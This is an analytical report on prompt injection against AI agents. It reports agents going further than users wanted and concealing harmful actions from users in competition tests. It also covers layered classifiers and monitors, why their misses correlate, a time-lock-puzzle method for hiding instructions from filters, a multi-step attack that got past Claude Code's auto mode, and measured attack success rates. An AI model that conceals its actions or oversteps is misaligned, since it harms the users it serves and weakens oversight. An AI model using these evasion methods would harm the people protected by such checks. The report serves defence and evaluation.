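The second layer checks the tool calls the agent proposes. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check, but most other actions go to a classifier, which is a separate language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results so that injected text can't reach the classifier directly, and removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade it to approve a call. Suppose a file tells the agent to post the project's passwords to an outside address. The classifier doesn't see the file's contents, but it does see the user's request to fix a bug and a command that would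 send the passwords to that address. It should block the command whatever prompted it.

The classifier has two stages, and their error rates show the threshold trade-off in a real product. The first is fast and tends to block. The second rechecks whatever the first flagged, using more careful reasoning.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
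|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions. In those actions, the agent went further than the user wanted, and no attacker was involved.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company has since strengthened the classifier after the safety organisation Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples, cutting the miss rate from 12% to 7%. In another test, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while human testers refused only 13.6%. Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and asked for more independent testing.

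### Do the two layers fail independently?

Anthropic writes that "the two layers compound", because an attack must get past the probe and then produce an action that the classifier approves. If the layers fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%.

The multiplication is only valid if the attacks that get past the first layer are no harder for the second layer than average. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two layers with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ that check the same input:

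$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same attacks. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the correlation is 0.3, both miss 3.7% of attacks, almost four times the 1% expected if the misses were unrelated. With a correlation of 1, the combined miss rate is 10%, so the second layer adds no protection.

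Yang measured how often checks on agents' actions miss the same dangerous actions. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, 1.1% would have gotten past both judges, but 5.2% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. The errors of one judge and a list of fixed rules were almost independent, because 1.3% got past both, close to the expected 1.4%. Part of the judges' correlation arises because some cases are hard for any judge, but Yang could not determine how much, with estimates ranging from 32% to 62%.

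Auto mode's layers are somewhere between these two pairs. They check different material, so they should miss fewer of the same attacks. But both use trained models to detect suspicious content or behavior, so an attack disguised as ordinary work could get past the probe and lead to an action that the classifier also misses. Neither of Anthropic's articles reports how often both layers miss the same attack. In a test Anthropic commissioned, no injection succeeded against its latest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off, so there was almost nothing left for the layers to catch.

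The two layers are less likely to fail independently against a determined attacker, who will look for inputs that get past both. Yang's test had no such attacker, and Yang warns against relying on the results when there is one. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks kept working when several filters were combined.

Two layers can miss the same attack, as a case from August 2026 shows. The security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run harmful code in auto mode through a series of steps that each looked reasonable. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attack worked in three or four out of five runs, depending on the set-up, though five runs are too few to estimate a rate. Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction. Without one,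 the probe had no obvious command to flag, and the steps the classifier checked looked like normal development work.

Adding a layer helps when it catches something the others miss, but its accuracy on its own is a poor guide to whether it will. Yang added cloud-security rules to the fixed rule list, which cut misses by 20% when the list was used alone. But when the list was combined with any three of the judges, the extra rules did not help the combination catch any more dangerous actions. False alarms also add up. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from separate measurements of seven jailbreak defences that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%.

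## Has it been proved that prompt injection cannot be eliminated?

No. Since mid-2025, several papers have proved that particular kinds of defence cannot be perfect, but none of the proofs covers every system a company could build or gives a minimum failure rate for a real product.

People look for a proof because testing can't settle the question. Someone might still build a better screen than the ones adaptive attackers have beaten. A proof could show that all screens of a certain kind, including those nobody has built yet, must fail on some input. That would rule out zero in the second sense, a zero success probability for every possible input. But a theorem only applies to systems that meet its assumptions, and the assumptions of these four theorems are quite demanding.

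### Hiding an instruction from a faster filter

A company that screens every document wants a filter that uses much less computing power than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that an attacker can exploit this gap, at least with some models. They write about users who request harmful content, but the same method could presumably hide a command in a web page or a CV.

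Their main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of writing malicious prompts for it such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. A filter that fast can block the malicious prompts only by blocking innocent ones about as often.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time to solve but very little time to set. The setter multiplies two large primes, $p$ and $q$, to get $n$, and picks a random number $r$. The answer to the puzzle is

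$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. Anyone who has only $n$ and $r$ must square $r$, square the result, and so on $t$ times. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the previous result. The setter has a shortcut, which is to replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

With $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, the solver squares ten times modulo 77 and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The setter divides $2^{10}=1024$ by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes $2^4=16$. With very large primes and $t$ at a billion, the setter still finishes almost at once, while everyone else has a billion squarings to do.

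The attack then has three steps:

1. The attacker encrypts the malicious instruction, using the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted text together look like random bits.
2. The attacker generates an ordinary-looking prompt with a language model, but uses those bits in place of the random draws that normally pick each token. Since the bits look random, the prompt looks like any other from the same source.
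3. The target model works backwards from the wording to recover the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

A filter could recover the bits too, but it can't solve the puzzle in the time it has. Without solving it, the filter can't distinguish the puzzle from the random bits behind an innocent prompt.

This assumes that nobody can greatly speed up the repeated squaring. Cryptographers have studied the problem for decades but have not proved that assumption, and a large enough quantum computer would break this version of the puzzle. Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with quantum-resistant puzzles.

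The bigger limitation is the target model, because no ordinary language model does anything like step 3. Ball and colleagues get their target by adding a decoder to an existing model. They acknowledge that its behaviour may be "contrived", but argue that contrived weaknesses have foreshadowed real attacks. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that seemed theoretical until a thief used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. This is a good reason for caution, but not evidence that any deployed model contains such a decoder.

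The theorem therefore rules out a general recipe for fast filters that would work on every model, though a good filter for one particular model may still be possible. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem, which only establishes that there are models on which these filters fail. The result matters most to a company whose model comes from a supplier it doesn't trust. The modified model behaves like the original on almost all ordinary prompts, so the company could not rule out a hidden decoder by testing prompts on it.

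Ball and colleagues also prove stronger versions, in which even filters slower than the model fail as long as they can't break the encryption. These versions need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but the model has to cooperate with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a key the attacker can use. Another version covers filters on the model's output, for cases where the harm depends on something no efficient filter can work out from the text.

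The main theorem doesn't cover filters with about as much computing power as the model, or filters with access to the model's internals, such as the probes described above. Ball and colleagues object that a company with the first kind of filter could use it in place of the model, and would then have to ask whether the filter itself is safe. Probes can still be unreliable, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's test showed.

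### Filters that rewrite prompts

Some filters rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of rejecting it, for example by cutting out a sentence. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that a rewriting filter cannot have all three of these properties:

- **Continuity:** similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- **Completeness:** every prompt is safe after the filter has processed it.

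They give each prompt $x$ a danger score $f(x)$, which also varies continuously, and call a prompt safe if its score is strictly below a threshold $\tau$. They assume that some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected (roughly, all in one piece).

In the simplest case, each prompt is a number between 0 and 1, its danger score is $f(x)=x$, and it is safe if it scores below the threshold of 0.5. The filter $D$ must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Safe prompts can be arbitrarily close to 0.5, so continuity forces $D(0.5)=0.5$. A score of 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the filter has failed. The general proof works the same way. A continuous filter that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave prompts at the edge of the safe region unchanged, and in a connected space such an edge always exists.

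The guaranteed failure in this example can be a single point. Suppose the filter leaves everything up to 0.5 unchanged and turns any larger $x$ into $1-x$, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1 and 0.51 becomes 0.49. This filter is continuous, preserves safe prompts and fails only at 0.5. A number picked at random from the interval has zero probability of being 0.5. If the designer also counted 0.5 as safe, the filter would never fail. Bhatt and colleagues accept that a failure at the threshold is harmless if the model's behaviour there is harmless.

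They do prove that a larger region stays unsafe, but only under an extra condition:

$$G > \ell(K+1)$$

Here $G$ is how steeply the danger score rises at the edge of the safe region, $\ell$ is the most the filter can change the score per unit of distance it moves a prompt, and $K$ is the most it can stretch the distance between two prompts. In the example, $G$ is 1. Moving a number changes its score by the same amount, so $\ell$ is also 1 for any filter that changes anything. $K$ is at least 1, because safe prompts stay where they are. The condition would require 1 to be greater than 2, so the stronger theorem doesn't apply.

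Bhatt and colleagues tested the stronger theorem by simulating filters that move prompts around a map of how GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to 82 kinds of prompt, 66 of them unsafe. For one smooth filter, the theorem predicted that 3 kinds would remain unsafe, and all 3 did, along with 65 others. But they had designed this filter to move prompts at almost a right angle (89.5 degrees) to the direction in which danger falls fastest, so it could protect little. Another simulated filter left no unsafe prompts, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it could jump up to eight squares across the map, which breaks continuity.

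Continuity is also a doubtful assumption for text. Prompts are strings of tokens, and there is no prompt halfway between "approve" and "reject". Changing one word can turn a harmless sentence into a command, and a good filter should treat the two sentences very differently.

Bhatt and colleagues have two replies. The first is that any finite set of measured scores fits some continuous function, and the theorem applies to this function. That is true, but the guaranteed failure may then lie between real prompts, at a point no attacker can type. The second is a version of the theorem for finite sets, which doesn't need continuity. It shows that if a filter preserves safe prompts and makes every prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Given a CV with a hidden command, the filter outputs the clean CV, as it would if the candidate had never added the command,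 which is what a company would want. Bhatt and colleagues themselves describe this as how such a defence works, not as a failure, and note that any logging of attacks has to happen before the filter. So their results allow a perfect filter for a finite set of texts.

The theorem doesn't cover filters that reject prompts, other discontinuous filters, safety training, changes to the model's architecture, checks on its output or human review. Most of the products in the previous section reject or flag content, so the theorem doesn't explain why adaptive attackers got past them. The proof assistant Lean has checked the mathematics, so the theorem is correct, but it is still unclear how many real defences meet its assumptions.

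### Telling trusted text from untrusted text

A model that could always tell who wrote each piece of text might not need a filter. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set a limit on how well anyone can do this from the model's representations, the lists of numbers that encode text inside the model. If half the text is trusted and half is untrusted, the lowest possible error rate is

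$$P_e = \frac{1-\mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. If $P(z)$ is the probability that a piece of trusted text has representation $z$, and $Q(z)$ is the same for untrusted text, then

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z |P(z)-Q(z)|$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no representation in common.

Suppose there are only three representations, A, B and C. Trusted text produces A 98% of the time, untrusted text produces B 98% of the time, and both produce C the other 2%. The differences are 0.98 for A, 0.98 for B and 0 for C, so TV, which is half their sum, is 0.98. The best method labels A as trusted and B as untrusted, and has to guess when it gets C. It guesses wrong half the time, so its error rate is 1%, which matches the formula.

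This 1% is an average over ordinary text, not an attack success rate. An attacker who finds wording that always produces C can do much better. The best method would then have to either let all of the attacker's text through as trusted or misclassify the 2% of trusted text that also produces C. However, a model can mistake the source of a command and still not follow it.

The formula is standard statistics, and the error is above zero only if the two distributions overlap. They do overlap for single tokens, because the word "the" has the same starting representation whoever wrote it. But a model's decisions depend on later layers, where the representation also reflects the word's position, the surrounding text and the role tags. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the distributions overlap in those layers too. They argue that attackers can forge role tags, but providers' software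 normally prevents this. When it does, the full input contains enough information to work out where every token came from. Whether a model keeps that information through all its layers has to be measured.

Pant and colleagues measured the difference in Llama 3.1 8B between 300 sequences from system prompts and 300 from user conversations. The two groups differed at all five layers tested, most at layer 8 and less towards the end of the model. The researchers conclude that the groups never separated completely. However, they measured maximum mean discrepancy, which doesn't convert into TV. If trusted text always produced the number 0 and untrusted text always produced 0.01, the discrepancy could be tiny even though TV would be 1, meaning the two could always be told apart. The system prompts and conversations also differed in subject and style, so the measurement doesn't isolate the effect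 of the source.

The role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues are better evidence that current models confuse sources, but they don't show that every possible model must.

Pant and colleagues also present a broader theorem about a property they call semantic-faithful control, which requires that rewording untrusted text without changing its meaning never changes the model's decisions about refusals, tool permissions and similar matters. They correctly argue that good behaviour on the training examples can't guarantee good behaviour on other wordings, because training covers a finite number of wordings while an attacker has an unlimited number. But the proof then concludes that the property must fail for some wording, which doesn't follow, because a model may behave correctly on wordings that nobody has checked.

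Semantic-faithful control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. A model that obeyed every planted command, however the attacker worded it, would satisfy the property perfectly but have no resistance to injection.

The theorem doesn't cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, models with permanent source labels that attackers can't forge, or systems in which outside software decides which tools the model may use. Permanent labels alone don't solve the problem because, as Pant and colleagues note, untrusted text could still influence the model's decisions even if its source were identified perfectly.

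### Claims that an agent cannot check

An agent can correctly identify where a message came from and still not know what to do. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no disguised command. The agent should pay if the approval is real and refuse if the sender made it up.

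If the agent has exactly the same information in both cases, it must pay with the same probability, $p$, in both. The false request succeeds with probability $p$, and the agent wrongly refuses the true one with probability $1-p$. An agent that pays 10% of the time stops 90% of the frauds but also refuses 90% of the people who are owed money. Better training can't lower both error rates, because the agent has no information that distinguishes the cases.

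Unlike the other arguments, this one gives an exact trade-off, but only for pairs of cases that the agent can't tell apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their theorem doesn't show that such pairs will always exist. If the agent can look up the approval in the company's records, ask the user or check a digital signature, the two cases no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision. This seems plausible, although a company can choose not to let an agent pay refunds based on an email.

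### Judging text and monitoring actions

A company can also check the model's outputs, regardless of the input. Such a check, or guard, is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that could produce any finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a given output is forbidden.

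An exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is decidable, the guard can run the algorithm that decides it. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists. To find out whether a string is forbidden, we can search for a prompt that can produce it, which must exist because the model can produce any string, and then give the prompt and the string to the guard. This procedure always finishes with the right answer, so the policy is decidable.

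A ban on listed phrases is decidable, because software can search the text for each phrase, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a file is undecidable. For any program P, one can write a script that simulates P without letting it touch any files, and then deletes a file if P finishes. To judge this script correctly, a guard must determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program.

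For an undecidable policy, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. Using a language model as the guard doesn't help, since a language model is also an algorithm. Randomness doesn't help either, because for every guard that makes random choices, there is some output that it misjudges at least half the time.

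Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to deployed models that have a maximum output length. Such a model has finitely many possible outputs, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be an exact guard. With 100,000 possible tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are about $10^{5000}$ outputs of full length alone, so nobody could write out the list, but the theorem doesn't rule out a more compact exact guard. Policies can also become decidable if programs have a time limit, because the guard can run each program up to the limit and check what it does.

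The results are also not specifically about prompt injection. One applies to a message recipient that can be made to run any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues warn that an agent that reads documents is not automatically such a recipient.

For prompt injection, the most useful part of their work is the comparison between guards and monitors. A guard judges a program before it runs, while a monitor checks each action just before the program performs it and can stop the program there. No guard can determine from the text of every script whether it will ever delete a file, but a monitor only has to wait for the delete command and block it. More generally, an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can determine whether a sequence of actions is forbidden. "No email to an outside address" and "no payment before a manager has approved it" both meet this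 condition if the software has a record of addresses and approvals.

Suppose a hidden line in a CV makes the recruitment assistant write a script that emails the other candidates' details to an outside address. The script may be long and confusing, and a guard could easily misjudge it. A monitor that checks the recipient of every outgoing email would stop the message without having to understand the script or the CV. The monitor enforces its rule exactly, whether or not the rule is a good one, so it would also stop an email that the recruiter had asked for if the rule forbade it.

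This guarantee holds only if the designer lists the forbidden actions in advance and the monitor receives every action and can stop it. It fails, for example, if the script can reach the internet by a route that the monitor doesn't cover.

It also disappears when the harm lies in the content of a permitted action. The recruitment assistant must be able to send the recruiter a ranking. A monitor can check that the ranking goes to the right person, but it would have to judge the text to block rankings that a hidden line has distorted. Amer and colleagues prove that no monitor can exactly enforce an undecidable policy on text.

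Another proof, in Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), shows how restricting an agent's tools can guarantee a limit on data leaks even if the model obeys the attacker. It applies to agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. If software removes every tool that an injection could call before the agent first reads untrusted content, and never restores them, an injection can't leak anything that the agent's normal work wouldn't also reveal to the attacker. The result has been checked with a proof assistant. It assumes, among other things, that each injection causes a single tool call, and it doesn't cover other kinds of sabotage. The restriction also limits what the agent can do. For example, an agent that loses its email tool on reading a message can't reply to it.

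### Why the theorems give no failure rate

Each of the results on filters and guards shows that every defence in a certain class can be defeated by some input or some model. The theorems don't establish how often such inputs turn up, which also affects the failure rate.

Amer and colleagues show how large the gap can be. Suppose a model's outputs in ordinary use follow some fixed probability distribution. Some finite set of outputs then accounts for all but one in a million of them. A guard that passes only the permitted members of this set never lets a forbidden output through, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one output in a million. Such a guard exists even when the policy is undecidable. The theorem says the guard must then be wrong about infinitely many outputs, but those outputs are very rare. Building the guard is difficult because someone has to work out which members of the set are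 permitted, and no single algorithm can do that for every set.

Attackers change this calculation because they look for the rare outputs on purpose. If an attacker accounts for a fraction $\alpha$ of uses, gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability $\sigma$, and causes a loss of at least $\lambda$ each time, the expected loss per use is at least

$$\alpha\sigma\lambda$$

If one use in 1,000 is by an attacker, attacks succeed 50% of the time, and each success costs $10,000, the expected loss is $5 per use, even if the guard almost never makes a mistake in ordinary use. The 50% is my assumption for this example and does not come from the theorem.

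 The value has to come from testing the actual system against capable attackers.

The same is true of the other results. Ball and colleagues prove that fast filters fail on a specially built model, but their proof gives no failure rate for an ordinary one. Bhatt and colleagues guarantee a failure, but it can be a single point. The formula from Pant and colleagues would give an error rate for identifying sources, but nobody has measured the TV it needs. All four theorems are compatible with a product that fails once in ten attacks and with one that fails once in ten million, so a very low measured rate doesn't refute any of them.

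| Result | What it rules out | Main assumptions | Failure it guarantees | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | A fast prompt filter that works for every model | Time-lock puzzles are secure; the filter is much faster than the model | Undetected malicious prompts for a specially built model | Filters as powerful as the model or with access to its internals |
| Bhatt and colleagues | A continuous rewriting filter that preserves safe prompts and makes every prompt safe | Prompts form a connected space; the danger score is continuous | At least one prompt exactly at the threshold | Filters that reject prompts or make jumps; training; output checks |
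| Pant and colleagues | Perfect identification of sources from overlapping representations | The representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap | An average error of (1−TV)/2 in identifying sources, with equal amounts of each | Separate processing; source labels that attackers can't forge; outside control of tools |
| Amer and colleagues | An exact output guard for an undecidable policy | The model can produce any finite string | Wrong verdicts on infinitely many outputs, which may be very rare | Outputs of limited length; decidable policies; monitors that can stop every listed action |

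## How close to zero are the measured success rates?

The lowest published success rate is zero. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that none of 1,290 attempts to attack a browser agent running Claude Opus 5 with full safeguards succeeded. When the company tested the same model as a coding agent without safeguards, an automated attacker succeeded at least once in a third of the scenarios. The results differ partly because of the safeguards and partly because the first counts attempts while the second counts scenarios.

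### Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results for agents that work in a web browser, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots and clicking. The table shows the share of injection attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All figures are for models with thinking switched on.

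| Agent | Scenarios × attempts | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 129 × 10 | 31.5% (81) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |
| Coding | 40 × 200 | 7.03% (23) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Computer use | 14 × 200 | 7.14% (7) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |

The safeguard in the browser test was auto mode, which checks both what the agent reads and what it does. The other two tests used only the probes that scan incoming content.

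Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, wrote the attacks for the browser test. Anthropic kept the 129 scenarios out of the model's training and chose ones in which the agent always saw the attack. A program checked whether each attack achieved its goal. The test ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that always uses at least the probes, so the 3.70% rate for the bare model doesn't apply to anything a Cowork customer would use.

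In this test, about 406 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but only one did with auto mode on. For Claude Mythos 5, the number fell from about 380 to zero. This is much better evidence for auto mode than the commissioned coding test described earlier, because hardly any attacks succeeded in that test even with auto mode off. However, Anthropic doesn't state whether the red-teamers could refine their attacks while auto mode was running. If they refined them only against the model without safeguards, a determined attacker might succeed more often.

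The attacker in the coding test was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and advice from human experts. About 45 of its 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, or one in 180. But the successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios, so Shade eventually broke about one scenario in three. The rate per attempt is more relevant to an organisation whose agent reads a page once, while the rate per scenario is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

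Shade was trained on earlier models before Anthropic used it on the newest ones. Its attacks were therefore tailored to other models' weaknesses, and an attacker trained directly on Opus 5 would probably succeed more often. Anthropic doesn't name the earlier models. If Opus 4.8 was one of them, the table overstates Opus 5's improvement over it. That is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because Opus 5 also did about 13 times better in the computer-use test, where the attacker trained directly on the test scenarios.

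In the computer-use test, all the successful attacks on Opus 5 were in a single scenario out of 14. That is 7% of scenarios, but with so few tested, the true share could plausibly be as high as 30%. Scenario counts are noisy in the coding test too. Adding the probes to Mythos 5 reduced the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11.

Without safeguards and with thinking, Claude Sonnet 5 gave way less often than Opus 5 in browser use (0.93% of attempts) and coding (0.31%). In computer use, it gave way in 2.25% of attempts, about four times Opus 5's rate.

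### What zero successes can show

A run of failures puts an upper limit on the true success rate, $p$, as in the earlier example of 100 failed attacks. For $n$ independent attempts, setting the chance that all of them fail, $(1-p)^n$, to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true success rate were above $3/n$, $n$ attempts would have less than a 5% chance of producing no successes, so when none succeed, $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

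None of the 1,290 browser attempts on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at 0.23%. For the 129 scenarios, the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios that an attacker with ten attempts would break is 2.3%. The test can't rule out a success rate of 0.23%, which would still be a problem at scale. If 10,000 agents read a malicious page, about 23 would follow its instructions.

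The lower bound assumes that the attempts are independent, and the results without safeguards show that they aren't. If every attempt on Opus 5 had independently succeeded 3.70% of the time, attackers would have broken about 40 of the 129 scenarios. They broke only 11, and about 43% of the attempts in those 11 succeeded. Some scenarios were evidently much easier to break than most, so a tenth failed attempt in the same scenario adds much less information than a failed attempt in a new one.

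A standard correction for clustered data divides the number of attempts by

$$1+(k-1)\rho$$

where $k$ is the number of attempts per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts in the same scenario. The results without safeguards imply a $\rho$ of roughly 0.4. If attempts against auto mode cluster in the same way, 1,290 of them are worth about 270 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.23% to about 1.1%.

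New kinds of attack are a bigger problem, because no correction can account for them. Anthropic chose the scenarios, and they are not a random sample of what attackers will write next year.

For example, Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each, and no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.42% per attempt. Yet within weeks, the August attack discussed earlier worked in most of Rehberger's runs, as he reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (published as wunderwuzzi, 2026). Even if it wasn't a classic prompt injection, someone relying on the 0.42% would have underestimated the danger of asking the agent to summarise a website.

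Earlier results of zero have not lasted either. In the tests that Anthropic published in May 2026, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 with safeguards and without thinking in any of the 129 browser scenarios, according to VentureBeat. In July, one of 1,290 attempts succeeded against the same model, again without thinking but this time with auto mode. That is no evidence that anything got worse, because both results are consistent with a true rate of around one in a thousand.

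The coding results changed much more. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding test without safeguards, VentureBeat reported. In July, Shade succeeded in 7% of attempts against the later Opus 4.8 with thinking and 17% without it. Presumably the attacks or scenarios had become harder, although the later model may also have been weaker. The 0% measured in February was no basis for predicting either.

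### The Gray Swan competition

Anthropic designed or commissioned all of these tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with many outside attackers, a public competition run by Gray Swan. The research team includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI models, so it isn't fully independent of the developers. But the attackers were members of the public competing for $40,000 in prizes, and the interface hid the models' names.

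Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and the attacker one place to plant text. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack normally counted as a success only if it caused the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Software checked the tool calls, and a language model judged the answer.

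The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results again look much worse when counted by scenario, since participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

These rates understate how often the agents did something harmful, because an attack usually didn't count if the agent's answer revealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Concealment makes an attack more dangerous, but a user whose files were sent to a stranger has lost them even if the agent reports it. The rates are also calculated over all attempts, including experiments that participants never submitted for judging. Of the attacks they submitted, 12.8% succeeded.

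Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they wanted. Real attackers would usually have to find this out first. That is a reasonable point about typical attackers, but "upper bound" is too strong. Successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. More skilled attackers would probably have achieved higher rates.

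The team then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 16% on Gemini 3 Pro and 53% on the open model Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, with success rates of 44–81%, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses would therefore do better to develop attacks against the most resistant model available.

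Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models with only small changes. One template presented the whole interaction as a simulation with its own control panel, and versions of it succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness comes from how developers train models to follow instructions in general, which seems plausible because models from many developers were affected.

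More capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its attack success rate was −0.31, too weak to be statistically significant with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on the science test, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than the model's capability.

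### A benchmark of fixed attacks

Running a competition for every new model would be slow, so Gray Swan and its partners also turn successful attacks into a benchmark. It measures how likely an attacker is to succeed within a given number of attempts. The version in the Opus 5 system card has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, or about 40 per scenario, chosen because they worked on several models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a larger version, with 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition.

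| Model | Anthropic's results, 1 attempt | Anthropic's results, 15 attempts | OpenAI's results, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% | – |
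| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model with results from both companies, and it did noticeably worse on OpenAI's larger version (27.0% against 20.0%), so the 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra isn't comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5. If OpenAI's version is harder for every model in the same proportion, GPT-6 Astra would score about 6% on the smaller one, close to Opus 4.8 and well behind Opus 5. This is a rough guess based on one model.

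The models also didn't run under the same conditions. Anthropic tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may include some. Any such safeguards would have helped Anthropic's competitors, so they can't explain Claude's lead. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on. Anthropic also warns that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable with the rest, because that model was one of the targets in the competition that produced the attacks. Attacks already refined against Gemini would work better on it.

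The benchmark's biggest limitation is that its attacks were written before the test and not revised for the model being tested. Opus 5's 2.0% attack success rate means that attacks developed against other models rarely work on it. The benchmark also keeps only attacks that work on several models, so it leaves out those that exploit a weakness in just one. To help developers improve their models, Gray Swan gives them the attacks that succeeded against those models, so newer models may have been trained on attacks similar to those in the benchmark.

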